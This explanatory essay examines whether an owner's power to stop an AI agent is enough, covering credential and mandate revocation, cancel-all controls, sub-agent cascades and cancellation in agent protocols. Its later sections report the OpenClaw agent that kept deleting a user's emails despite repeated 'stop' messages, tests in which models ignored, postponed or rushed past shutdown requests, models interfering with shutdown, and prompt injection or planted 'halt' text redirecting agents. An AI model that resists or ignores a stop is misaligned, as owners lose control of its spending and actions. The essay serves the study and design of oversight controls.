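# An owner's power to stop their AI agent, and where it falls short

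## What it means to stop an agent, and the argument that the owner's stop is enough

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on outside systems to reach a goal someone has set for it. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent decides what to do while it runs and then does it, as South explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). People and companies use agents to buy goods, book travel, answer mail and negotiate, and they usually keep some power to stop them. Computer security, law and economics all bear on whether that power is enough or whether someone else should also be able to stop the agent.

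A company that runs twelve cafés might use an agent to buy its supplies. The agent tracks stock levels, compares prices and places orders with about forty sellers. It also starts *sub-agents*, which are further agents that each receive part of its authority: one for coffee, one for dairy and one for packaging. The café company is the *owner*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts (in law, the "principal"). A software contractor runs the agent from day to day and is therefore the *operator*. In a smaller business, the owner and operator would often be the same person. Everyone else whom the agent affects is a *third party*, including the sellers and a rival café that can't buy oat milk because the agent has bought all the stock.

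The company has given its agent a *mandate*, a recorded grant of authority with limits and an end date. The agent may buy café supplies from approved sellers, for up to £20,000 a month, until the end of the year. The company has also given it *credentials*, which let it act on other people's systems. These are a card number, passwords for the sellers' websites, and digital tokens that the sellers' ordering software accepts as proof that a request comes from the company. The mandate sets what the agent is allowed to do, but the credentials can let it do more. If the card has a limit of £50,000, the agent can overspend its mandate by £30,000 without any seller noticing. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make the same distinction between the tools within an agent's reach and the uses its owner has authorised, and they point out that an agent can complete its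 task and still exceed its authority along the way.

Many agents log in as their owner. South objects that the service cannot then tell the agent from the person, and argues that agents should prove a limited authority of their own. Sharing a login also makes an agent harder to stop, because a company whose agent uses the company's own password cannot shut the agent out without changing the password for everybody.

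### Four things that "stop" can mean

Suppose the agent starts ordering far too much. The company might do any of four things that people call stopping the agent.

The contractor can end the agent's process by shutting down the program on the server where it runs, and that program then makes no further decisions. But the sellers already have the orders it sent, a standing milk order still renews every Monday, and the card number is still saved in forty customer accounts. The packaging sub-agent may be running on another machine and keep buying boxes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work across organisational boundaries, lists the risk that sub-agents keep running, unseen and ungoverned, after someone terminates the agent supervising them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, adds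 that somebody can start the same program again on a different server.

The company can instead cancel the agent's open work. A *cancel-all control* cancels every open order or task with one command. If it succeeds, the sellers drop the pending orders. But the agent is still running and still has its mandate, so when it finds low stock and no deliveries on the way, it orders again.

*Revocation* withdraws the agent's authority by cancelling a mandate or credential before it expires. The program may keep running and drawing up purchases that sellers now refuse. Any mandate or credential the company forgot to revoke still works. An order that a seller accepted before the revocation also goes through if the seller's system checks the token only when the order comes in.

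Undoing what the agent did is a separate task, which may involve returning the cups, asking for refunds and explaining the situation to the supplier. The company can do all of this while the agent is still authorised and buying more cups. It can also end the process, cancel the orders and revoke every credential without undoing anything. Perez lists effects that survive a halt at any point in the system, including messages already sent, payments made and database records changed. Some of these can be reversed with some expense or effort, but others cannot, such as when the agent has told a seller the highest price the company would pay.

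Something new can still happen after an owner ends the process, cancels the work and revokes the credentials all at once. Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that applies to the cafés with little change. The coffee sub-agent reserves 200 kilos of beans with a roaster and leaves a message in the roaster's queue to turn the reservation into an order. The company then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees the process exit. All of these reports are true, but the order still goes through because the queue had already accepted the message and the roaster's system continues to process the queue.

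The company takes the reports to prove more than they do. According to Zhu and Wang's analysis, a confirmed cancellation shows that one system accepted or attempted a change in the task's status. A process exit shows that one program ended. Revoking a token shows that its issuer no longer honours it, but other credentials the agent obtained with that token may still work, and work that others accepted on the strength of it may still go ahead. None of the three reports covers a message already delivered to someone else. The order for beans is an *in-flight action*, one that started before the stop and can still take effect after it.

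An owner can also stop too much. In the same example, the remote worker that handles the message serves two independent sources of authority. If the roaster's delivery scheduler also worked for a hotel next door, a café company that shut down everything its agent had touched would also cut off the hotel's deliveries.

A reasonable standard for an owner's stop is that, once the owner gives the command, the agent and its sub-agents cause no new effects under the owner's authority, or none after a delay short enough not to matter. Meeting it requires ending the process, the open work and the authority, and having some way to deal with actions in flight. It does not require undoing earlier effects. Zhu and Wang's much stricter test of whether an agent's authority has really ended also leaves in place effects that took hold before the cut-off. The lack of an undo makes a late stop more harmful,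 but it is not an argument against leaving the stop with the owner in particular, since nobody's halt can take back a delivered pallet.

### The owner as the person who stops the agent

OpenAI published an early statement of the principle in 2023, when agents could complete only a narrow range of real tasks. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues called the ability to turn an agent off a "critical backstop" against accidental and deliberate harm. They proposed that the firm supplying an agent should make sure its user can always shut it down, and that the agent should have no way to interfere. The user should be able to revoke one category of access, such as financial credentials, or stop the agent entirely, and do the same to every sub-agent. The agent should also be prepared to be stopped partway through a task. If it has invited two of five people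 to a meeting when its user stops it, it should already have prepared a notice telling those two that the meeting may not happen.

Companies now sell controls of this kind. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue, and the company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This both ends the process and withdraws the agent's authority, but in the café example it would not stop a shipment of beans that the roaster has already agreed to send.

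Shavit and colleagues wrote that a user may be "unwilling or unable" to shut down an agent while it causes harm, and suggested that the company running the system, or the owner of the hardware it runs on, might then do so. Anyone who argues for relying on the agent's owner to stop it has to address that suggestion.

### The argument in five premises

*Halt authority* is the recognised power to stop an agent. The argument is that society can leave it with the owner alone, and it rests on five premises:

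1. The owner's stop works.
2. The owner learns of trouble, and reaches the stop, in time.
3. The owner has reason to use it.
4. The person holding the stop is present and really is the owner.
5. Giving the stop to anyone else as well would do more harm than good.

We shouldn't expect premises 1 to 4 to hold in every case, because owners fall asleep, lose their phones and misread their dashboards. If they did, owners would stop every agent that needed stopping, and a second holder would bring only drawbacks. Premise 5 is meant to cover the cases owners miss. It compares the harm that a second holder would prevent in those cases with the harm that the second holder would do through mistaken halts, through abuse, and by making agents less useful to the people who rely on them. The argument can therefore still hold if owners' lapses are rare or do little harm. It is much weaker if there is a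 whole class of agents whose owners predictably will not stop them.

If premise 1 fails and the owner's stop does not work, a second party with the power to stop the agent helps only if it controls something the owner does not, as is often the case. Perez finds that control over a running agent is split between several firms: the model's provider can stop the model from answering, the firm that deployed the agent can cut its access to tools, and a cloud company can shut down the server.

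### Why leave it to the owner?

The case for leaving the stop to the owner is strong, first because the owner knows more than outsiders do. An order for 400 kilos of flour in one week looks like a malfunction to the bank and to the mill, but the café company knows whether it has agreed to cater for a festival. It also knows what a halt would disrupt, including which of its cafés would run out of milk tomorrow. Shavit and colleagues observe that shutting an agent down can do more harm than leaving it on, as when a faulty agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency. An outsider who saw only the fault would wrongly shut that agent down.

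Owners also bear the losses from many of their agents' mistakes. In a hypothetical example from the white paper, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. That user has a reason to watch the agent more closely next time, even without a regulator. When the person who can stop the agent also bears the loss from its error, they have a very strong incentive to stop it.

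Besides knowledge and incentives, the owner can claim a right to stop the agent. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that an agent asserts no entitlement of its own but is a means for its principal to exercise an entitlement the principal already has. They compare it to a web browser, and to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, where anyone who blocks the surrogate also blocks the patient. Agency law, the body of rules on people who act for others, supports this claim because it makes an agent owe its principal loyalty, care and obedience. The duty of obedience plainly covers an order to stop. And if the café company may buy its own flour, an outsider who halts its purchasing agent interferes with the company as well as its software.

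Zhang and Xu (2026) make an economic version of the point in *Delegation Rights*. They model a user, an agent provider and a platform, each of which invests before they bargain over the gains. They define an agent's authority as revocable because the user must be able to end it, but a problem arises when the platform can also end it at will. The café company might spend months teaching its agent the catalogue of one big wholesaler. A wholesaler free to shut the agent out could then demand a fee to let it back in, and a company that foresaw this would spend less on the agent in the first place. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and it gives owners a reason to fear outside vetoes even before anyone uses one.

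Sole control also makes it clear who was responsible. If the cafés' agent misbehaves for a week and only the company could have stopped it, there is little doubt that the company was responsible for letting it continue. Perez notes that escalators are different, because anyone may press the red button and it may be impossible to trace responsibility afterwards.

These arguments support premise 5 less than they first appear to. Pattison and colleagues and Zhang and Xu are writing about platforms that refuse access to agents, often with a commercial motive. A public body that could halt an agent only in an emergency, and that had nothing to sell to the cafés, would pose a much smaller hold-up problem. Pattison and colleagues also accept outside restrictions that address a concrete risk by the least restrictive means, and they count fraud, safety and the privacy of third parties among the legitimate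 grounds. They defend a presumption in the owner's favour, but premise 5 requires the stronger claim that a second holder is, all things considered, not worth having.

### Cases that test the premises

The hard cases for premise 1, that the stop works, are technical and legal. Some credentials keep working after they are revoked, some cancellations reach the seller after the order has gone through, and some sub-agents never receive the stop command. Sellers who have not heard that the agent's authority has ended may also have a legal right to rely on it.

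Whether premise 2 holds depends on timing. Perez describes an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, so even an attentive owner cannot stop it in time. He also describes one that drifts from its task in steps so small that no single step would justify a stop, and its owner may never have a reason to check on it.

Premise 3, that the owner has reason to act, may fail when the owner benefits from the agent's conduct. The purchasing agent might reserve scarce stock with ten sellers, buy from the cheapest and cancel the other nine reservations at the last minute. The cafés get a good price and nine sellers lose a day's trade, but the only party who can stop the agent has no reason to. In the extreme case, the owner set up the agent to defraud people. Zhang and Xu worry about platform vetoes, but they also conclude that under user control,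 agent providers have no private incentive to address some risks to platforms, counterparties and other users.

Premise 4 may not hold when the owner is missing or when someone else is posing as the owner. The owner may be dead or on a long flight, or may be a company that no longer exists. A thief may have the password, which gives them control of both the agent and the stop. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the house is a child with no account on the system.

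Evidence on premise 5 has to come from outsiders who hold, or might hold, *backup halt authority*, the power to stop an agent when its owner does not or cannot. The relevant questions are how often they would halt the wrong agent and whether rules could confine them to serious cases. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues feared that such shutdowns would become a way to police harmless uses, and Perez warns that each additional holder gives impostors one more person to impersonate.

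## Withdrawing an agent's mandate and credentials

The argument's first premise is that the owner can stop the agent. Whether revocation does so depends largely on other companies. The café company can remove a mandate from its own records in a second, but the agent can go on buying until the roaster, the dairy and the card company start refusing its orders. How soon they refuse depends on what they check before accepting an order.

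### How a mandate reaches an agent

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases that agents make for people. Google announced it in September 2025, and according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its sign-in standards. Under AP2, a mandate is a signed digital document that a seller's software can check. AP2's *Agent Authorization* divides the process into two steps, giving the agent its authority and using that authority.

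The first step is *mandate delegation*. The agent drafts the mandate, and the owner reads the draft on a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. If the owner approves, the trusted surface produces a signed mandate and passes it to the agent, which stores it. *Action authorization* comes later, at checkout. When the seller asks the agent to prove its authority, the agent presents the mandate. The seller checks that the mandate is genuine and allows this purchase, then returns a signed receipt recording whether it accepted.

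Mandates can be closed or open. A *closed* mandate covers one particular purchase, such as 20 kilos of a named coffee at a named price. An *open* mandate sets limits and lets the agent choose the purchase, so the café company would need one if it wanted its agent to shop overnight. The open mandate might list the approved sellers, the acceptable products and a budget. It also contains the agent's public key, which anyone can use to check signatures made with the agent's matching private key. When the agent finds a suitable deal, it writes a closed mandate for that deal, signs it with the private key, and presents both mandates to the seller. The seller can then confirm that the company approved the limits, that this agent chose the purchase, and that the purchase is within the limits.

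Each purchase needs a pair of mandates. The *checkout mandate* covers the goods and goes to the seller. The *payment mandate* covers the money and goes to a *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, which checks it before releasing a payment token for the seller to charge. (Descriptions of AP2 from 2025 refer to "intent" and "cart" mandates, the names in an earlier version.)

### Taking a mandate back under AP2

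AP2 relies mainly on expiry to end a mandate. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. In one published example, a mandate to buy a pair of limited-edition trainers lasts an hour. The expiry field is optional in a closed mandate, where expiry matters less because the mandate applies to only one checkout.

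AP2 largely lacks a way to revoke a mandate. Its verification rules have the seller check the chain of signatures, confirm that the closed mandate is consistent with the open one, and test the purchase against each limit. They include no step for checking whether the owner has withdrawn the mandate, though they leave part of the signature processing to a separate draft, Delegate SD-JWT. A mandate may also carry extra fields from the credential format AP2 builds on, so a developer could add a pointer to a list of revoked mandates, but AP2's own rules don't require sellers to check it.

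The same gap appears on the seller's side. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a standard that lets agents use online shops. The August 2026 version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires a seller to check a mandate's signature, its link to the right key, and its expiry date. The extension's seven error codes include one for an expired mandate but none for a revoked one. A seller that made only the required checks would accept an unexpired mandate even if the owner had withdrawn it an hour earlier.

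Short expiry works well for a one-off purchase, such as a pair of trainers, but many jobs that people give agents last for months. An AP2 payment mandate can authorise up to twelve monthly payments, and such a mandate has to stay valid for most of a year. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends that the shopping agent give its user a way to manage active mandates of this kind. Managing them from an outside trusted surface, such as a separate wallet app, is beyond the specification's scope.

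This is an awkward place for the control, because it belongs to the software that the owner may be trying to stop. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the grounds that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in text take over the agent that reads it. A hijacked agent might keep a copy of its mandate after the owner pressed "delete", and that copy would work as well as the original unless something outside the agent had changed.

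The owner would do better to disable the agent's private key, because an open mandate is useless without a signature from that key. AP2 suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it, or leaving this job to an outside provider. If the café company does either, it can disable every open mandate tied to the key by disabling the key itself, provided that nobody has copied it.

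The owner can also notify the credential provider, which can decline to issue the payment token that each purchase needs. This is useful because one refusal covers all forty sellers. AP2 also permits payment companies to invalidate tokens already issued, although it mentions this only as a defence against an agent that spends the same mandate twice. But AP2 also allows the shopping agent to supply the stored cards itself, and in that case the owner would have to call the bank.

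### Access tokens, refresh tokens and local checks

Agents get many of their other credentials through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to use your account. An *authorization server* issues the agent two kinds of token. The agent sends an *access token* with every request to a service, such as a seller's ordering system. Access tokens usually expire quickly. A *refresh token* lasts longer, and the agent sends it only to the authorization server, to get a new access token. With a refresh token, an agent can work for months on access tokens that each last ten minutes.

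RFC 7009, a 2013 standard, defines the request used to revoke a token at an authorization server. Revoking the refresh token is most important for the owner, because if the server revokes only the current access token, the agent may use the refresh token to get a new access token.

Whether a revoked access token stops working depends on how the service checks it. Some services check the token with the authorization server on every request, so they refuse the agent's next request after a revocation. Others use the issuer's public key to verify the token's signature and expiry time locally, without contacting the authorization server. Local checks are fast and keep working when that server is down. But revoking a token doesn't change its signature or expiry time, so it still passes local checks until it expires.

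Suppose an agent buys advertising slots at $40 each, one every 5 seconds, using a token that lasts 10 minutes. Its owner revokes the token at minute 2, but the seller checks only the signature and expiry time, so it accepts the token for another 8 minutes. In that time, the agent can buy 96 more slots for $3,840, even though its owner has withdrawn its authority.

The owner in this example was fairly lucky with the timing. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a paper on revocation among cooperating agents, suggest budgeting for the worst case with a simple formula:

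*actions on stale authority = rate of action × (token lifetime + delay in spreading the news)*

The two times add up because the authorization server might issue a fresh ten-minute token just before it hears about the revocation. If the news takes 30 seconds to reach it, the advertising agent can make up to 126 purchases, worth $5,040. With no delay at all, the maximum depends only on how long the token lasts:

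| How the seller checks | Most purchases after revocation | Most money spent |
|---|---|---|
| Locally, 1-hour token | 720 | $28,800 |
| Locally, 10-minute token | 120 | $4,800 |
| Locally, 1-minute token | 12 | $480 |
| With the issuer, every time | 0 | $0 |

The figures leave out work that the seller accepted before the revocation, which the next section covers.

Shorter-lived tokens are the obvious remedy, but they make the agent depend more on the authorization server. An agent that uses one-minute tokens with forty sellers has to renew them 2,400 times an hour, and if the server fails for more than a minute, the agent stops partway through its task. Checking every token with the issuer also requires the issuer's server to be available. A seller could compromise by checking the token locally for a £5 order and with the issuer for a £5,000 order. A draft agent identity protocol on the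 website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, allows some of this flexibility. Under that draft, whether a service consults the central registry depends on the token's tier, its revocation-checking mode and the rules for cached answers.

South considers time limits badly suited to agents that act very fast, and proposes limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A token good for ten purchases would cap the advertising agent's spending at $400, even if the revocation never arrived. But somebody has to count the purchases. If forty sellers each checked the token on their own, each might allow ten purchases, and the agent could spend $16,000. AP2's budget limit also requires someone to track how much the agent has already spent under the mandate. The credential provider is well placed to do this, because all the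 payments go through it.

Another approach is to notify the services of the revocation. Companies can do this in close to real time through the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol for sharing security events. If a notice reached the advertising seller after 15 seconds, and the seller acted on it at once, the agent would make 3 more purchases instead of 96, and the loss would be $120. South also describes OpenID Provider Commands, which let an identity provider order a service directly to end an account's session. Either method helps only with the services that have adopted it. If 39 of the cafés' sellers receive such notices and one does not, the agent can keep buying from that one until its token expires.

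How long a revocation takes to work depends largely on design choices that the owner often doesn't make. The authorization server sets the token's lifetime, and the seller decides whether to check the token locally. But an owner can find out both in advance and, with a rough idea of how fast the agent spends, work out what a late stop would cost.

### Card tokens and blockchain allowances

A *card token* is a substitute card number that a bank or card network ties to the real card and can restrict to one agent, one seller or one purchase. If the café company cancels its agent's card token, its staff can keep using the real card. Card payments normally need the bank's approval at the time of purchase, so the bank can decline the agent's next attempt even if the seller knows nothing about mandates or revocation.

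Agents can also pay with cryptocurrency. AP2's published samples include one for x402, a standard for crypto payments. Many digital currencies on Ethereum, including coins pegged to the dollar, follow the ERC-20 standard, which lets an owner give another account an *allowance*. If the café company gives its agent an allowance of $50,000, the agent can move up to that much of the company's money without asking again. Under the basic standard, allowances have no expiry date.

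To revoke the allowance, the company sends a new transaction that sets it to zero. As with any other payment instruction, the company must sign the transaction with its own key and usually pay a fee, and the transaction has no effect until the network includes it in a block. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so the wait is often short, but it can be much longer if the network is busy and the company has offered a low fee. The advertising agent would make two or three purchases between one block and the next.

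A hostile agent could do far more damage in that time. Transactions waiting for confirmation are often public, so the agent might see the revocation coming, offer a higher fee to get its own transaction confirmed first, and transfer the whole remaining allowance at once. The size of the allowance therefore matters more than the speed of the revocation. An owner who tops up a small allowance each day risks losing only that day's allowance.

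Blockchain allowances have an advantage over locally checked tokens. The network that records the allowance also moves the money, so once it has confirmed the revocation, nobody can spend using an old copy. With a card token, the owner depends on a bank to act on the cancellation, but gets an answer faster and doesn't have to get the revocation processed ahead of the agent's transactions.

### Sub-agents

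*Cascade revocation* takes back an agent's authority and any authority its sub-agents got from it, all the way down the chain. OAuth's standard revocation message does not do this. It revokes one token at a time, and sub-agents' tokens stay valid after the agent above them loses its own (Chen and Su, *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, 2026).

The difficulty of passing a revocation down to sub-agents depends on how they got their tokens. South compares two methods. In *token exchange*, the main agent requests a narrower token from the authorization server for the coffee sub-agent. This takes time, but it keeps control in one place and makes revocation simpler. With other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the main agent can narrow its own token without contacting the issuer. The coffee sub-agent can then narrow it again for a helper, and so on. South finds no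 clear and immediate way to send a revocation down such a chain and calls the problem largely unsolved. The issuer may have no record of which tokens exist, which makes them hard to revoke.

Chen and Su of China Mobile propose a new command for authorization servers. The owner or administrator names an agent instead of a token, gives a reason, and chooses how far down the chain the revocation goes. A depth of 0 revokes only the named agent, while −1 also revokes everything below it. The server replies with a list of what it did. In their example, one command revokes an agent, three sub-agents and fifteen tokens between them, and the reply has a space for failures. Such a reply would be an improvement for owners, because the success code that servers return under RFC 7009 gives no details of what happened.

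The proposal also allows an administrator to suspend an agent for a set number of seconds, or to remove only some of its permissions. Owners might well use a temporary stop sooner than a permanent one, because a false alarm would do them less harm.

However, it is only an Internet-Draft, a working document that lasts six months at most and, according to its front matter, should be cited only as work in progress. Chen and Su dated it April 2026, and it was due to expire on 29 October 2026 unless someone updated or replaced it. Its security section is still blank, which is a serious omission because the command can shut down a whole family of agents and an attacker would want to use it too. The draft has an error code for callers who lack permission to revoke an agent, but no rule about who should have that permission.

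### When a sub-agent works for two owners

Cascades also work properly only if each sub-agent has one source of authority. The roaster's delivery scheduler has two sources, the cafés' coffee sub-agent and the hotel next door, and it passes jobs to an agent that books drivers. A cascade from the café company's agent would stop both the scheduler and the driver-booking agent, which would disrupt the hotel's deliveries too.

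Liu and colleagues call this *over-revocation* and the opposite failure *under-revocation*. If the cafés' packaging sub-agent has passed authority to a booking agent at a haulage company, a cascade that covers only the café company's own systems stops the packaging sub-agent, but the booking agent carries on even though it has no other source of authority.

Their solution is to revoke a single delegation rather than an agent. They draw a graph, *G*, in which every agent is a point and every delegation is an arrow, or *edge*, from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. The owners' trusted starting points are the *roots*. An agent has authority if it is possible to get to it from some root by following valid arrows. When an owner withdraws the delegation *e*, the agents that should lose their authority are

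*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that the arrows connect to a root, and the symbol ∖ means "without". The owner's software lists the agents that have authority now, removes the withdrawn arrow, lists the agents again, and revokes any that are missing from the second list. The hotel still has its own arrow to the scheduler, so the scheduler and the driver-booking agent below it stay on the list. The haulage company's agent is no longer on the list, so the software revokes it.

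When an owner withdraws several delegations at once, the software has to remove all of their arrows before it makes the new list. Suppose the café company has a purchasing agent and a catering agent, each of which has given authority to the coffee sub-agent, and the company withdraws both delegations after a security breach. Software that checks the delegations one at a time finds each time that the coffee sub-agent still has authority from the other agent, so it revokes nothing. In nearly 40,000 simulated cases on random graphs, handling the delegations separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

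Liu and colleagues tested ordinary cascades by running 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and recording which agents gave authority to which. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. They then simulated withdrawing 1,960 delegations. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases. A cascade confined to one company's systems was right in 49.0%, and it missed something in all 880 cases where the affected agents lay across a company boundary. Their own method was right every time, but this is weak evidence for it because they also used it to define the right answer. They designed the workflows themselves, so the percentages are better evidence of how cascades fail than of how often businesses will face such failures.

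The scheduler should keep running for the hotel but must stop spending the café company's money. The formula determines which agents keep some authority, but an agent that keeps the hotel's authority could misuse the cafés' unless somebody records the two separately. VERA's records name a customer account for each permission, which would let a seller keep them apart. But Liu and colleagues say a different rule is needed when an agent's authority depends on the path by which the agent received it, and such cases are common when one agent serves several owners.

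The method also requires each company in the chain to sign a record of the delegations it gives and accepts, so that a seller can check a revocation without asking a central authority. Checking 2,000 agents takes less than half a second. But a company that signed false records could defeat the system, and VERA leaves open how news of a revocation reaches everyone. Even with a complete and accurate list of agents to refuse, the cafés can still lose $3,840 if the list reaches the seller eight minutes late.

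### Removing the agent altogether

An agent can lose every token and still have an account, so South distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from *de-provisioning*, the permanent removal of its identity and everything that identity entitles it to. If the café company revokes its agent's tokens but a wholesaler still lists the agent as an authorised buyer, the agent, or a thief who has taken it over, may be able to sign in and get new ones.

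In a company, de-provisioning starts at the identity provider, the central system that manages accounts for staff and software. An administrator deletes the agent's identity there, which should also invalidate its credentials. The identity provider then notifies outside services so they can remove the agent from their access lists. Someone must also transfer or close whatever the agent owned, which for the cafés might include its order histories and its accounts with sellers. Companies use a standard called SCIM to create and remove staff accounts across many services, and in 2025 developers were experimenting with an extension that would give agents their own kind of record. The process looks simpler for consumers, who delete the agent from the platform or withdraw its permissions and rely on the platform to do the rest.

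An owner who needs to stop an agent quickly should revoke its access first and delete its accounts later. Deleted accounts are slow to restore if the alarm was false, and the agent's account with a seller may be the only way to cancel orders the agent has already placed.

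## Cancelling work that is already under way

Revoking an agent's credentials limits what it can do next, but the agent may already be halfway through a job. The owner can ask it to stop by sending a message, which the model may or may not follow. The owner can also stop it with a command that ordinary software carries out regardless of the model's output. Someone typing "stop" into a phone may not be able to tell which of the two they are using.

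In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, repeatedly told an AI agent to stop, without effect. Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions by chat message. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explained that the agent was supposed to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and do nothing without approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was big enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to stay within the model's limits. The instruction to wait for approval was lost, and the agent started deleting email.

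At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands to delete more emails. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, could stop it only by killing every process on the machine. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

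OpenClaw did have a stop command that bypassed the model. If a message consisted only of "/stop", or of one of six words such as "stop" and "abort", the software ended the run itself. None of Yue's messages matches the list used at the time, which appears in OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, so the software probably passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw (2026) added all three of Yue's phrases to the list in version 2026.2.24.

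The stop still depends on the owner's wording. "Stop deleting my emails" is not among the stop phrases listed in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, so by default it goes to the model before the next step. If the agent has started a background process, the owner should ask the agent to kill it, according to the documentation, so stopping that process also depends on the model.

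### How often agents stop when asked

In June 2026, Munirathinam tested whether agents obey a halt that arrives in the middle of a task (*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*). Each agent was given a routine check of a server's disk space, memory and workload. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. In half the trials the notice came at the end of a command's output, where a server could most easily put it. In the other half it came as a message in the conversation.

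OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the check. The position of the notice affected only whether the agent mentioned it afterwards. The agent did so in all 20 trials with the notice in a conversation message and in none of the 20 with it in the output. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped much more often, in 16 of 20 trials with the notice in the output.

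GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, were old models by then. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones in October by inserting shutdown requests into recorded programming work. In its 63,000 tests, each agent could check whether a request carried its operator's digital signature. Across three sets of tasks, the agents refused, postponed or ignored between 0.8% and 3.6% of the requests. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set, while Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.1%.

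Most of the models did worse when they could not check the signature. On the hardest set, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23.0% of tests and Qwen in 47.5%. Some failures came from misreading the request. After receiving a notice that the budget was nearly gone and the agent must terminate, Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Training agents to obey every stop message to fix this would be a mistake. Biyani and colleagues also hid stop requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. The right response was to keep working, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. If the cafés' purchasing agent stopped whenever it read the word "halt", a seller could stop it by putting the word in a product description.

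Owners may also want to change a job rather than end it, such as by cancelling the oat milk but keeping the coffee. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which a user added to, revised or withdrew part of a request midway. Even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions the user had just changed.

In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Perez argues that an instruction to allow shutdown is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

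Stopping the agent from outside avoids this problem. Munirathinam built an *interceptor*, ordinary code that scans everything the agent's tools return and ends the agent's loop as soon as a halt notice appears. It stopped six models in 120 of 120 trials on a simulated task. When the same models received the notice without the interceptor, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials and took 195 further actions in total. Munirathinam acknowledges that the design guarantees a perfect score, so the result mainly confirms that the code worked with six real models. The interceptor also controls only the agent's loop, so it can't stop an order that has already gone out to a seller.

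### Cancel-all controls on trading venues

Firms that trade by computer have long needed a way to stop a faulty program that has thousands of open orders. Many exchanges offer cancel-all controls for different kinds of failure.

With a *mass cancel*, the firm sends one message and the exchange cancels all of the firm's open orders, or all those in a particular market. The exchange's matching system handles orders and cancellations one at a time, so an order either trades before the cancellation reaches it or never trades, and the firm finds out which. Completed trades stand, and the program can send new orders a moment later, so the firm has to block those as well.

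With *cancel on disconnect*, the exchange cancels a firm's open orders if its connection drops, so the firm can cancel them without sending a message by disconnecting its program. A brief network fault has the same effect. A firm that has just bought in one market and is waiting to sell in another could lose the sell order that was protecting it. Some exchanges also leave longer-lasting orders in place even when the connection drops.

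*Timed cancel* can deal with a program that has frozen while its connection stays open. The firm sets a countdown of, say, 60 seconds and resets it every 20 seconds. If the resets stop, the exchange cancels the firm's orders when the countdown ends. But a program that is buying the wrong things may still reset the countdown on time, so it is safer to have a separate monitoring program send the resets and withhold them when something looks wrong.

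The café company can't copy these controls directly, because no exchange stands between its agent and the forty sellers. Each seller keeps its own order records and has its own rule for when an order becomes binding. Perhaps the closest substitute is a reservation that lapses unless the company confirms it. For example, the roaster could set beans aside for ten minutes, then put them back on sale if the company hadn't confirmed.

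### What MCP and A2A promise

Agents use shared protocols to work with outside systems, and two of the best known include a way to cancel a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another, which may belong to a different company.

Neither A2A nor MCP guarantees that cancelling a task will stop the work. According to Zhu and Wang, A2A specifies an attempt to cancel, which may leave some of the work underneath the task running. MCP treats cancellation as an *eventually consistent* change in the task's status, so some of the systems involved may not register it for a while.

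*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) points out that A2A's cancellation also applies to individual tasks. If the cafés' agent had three open tasks with each of forty sellers, cancelling them all would take 120 requests and a complete list of the tasks.

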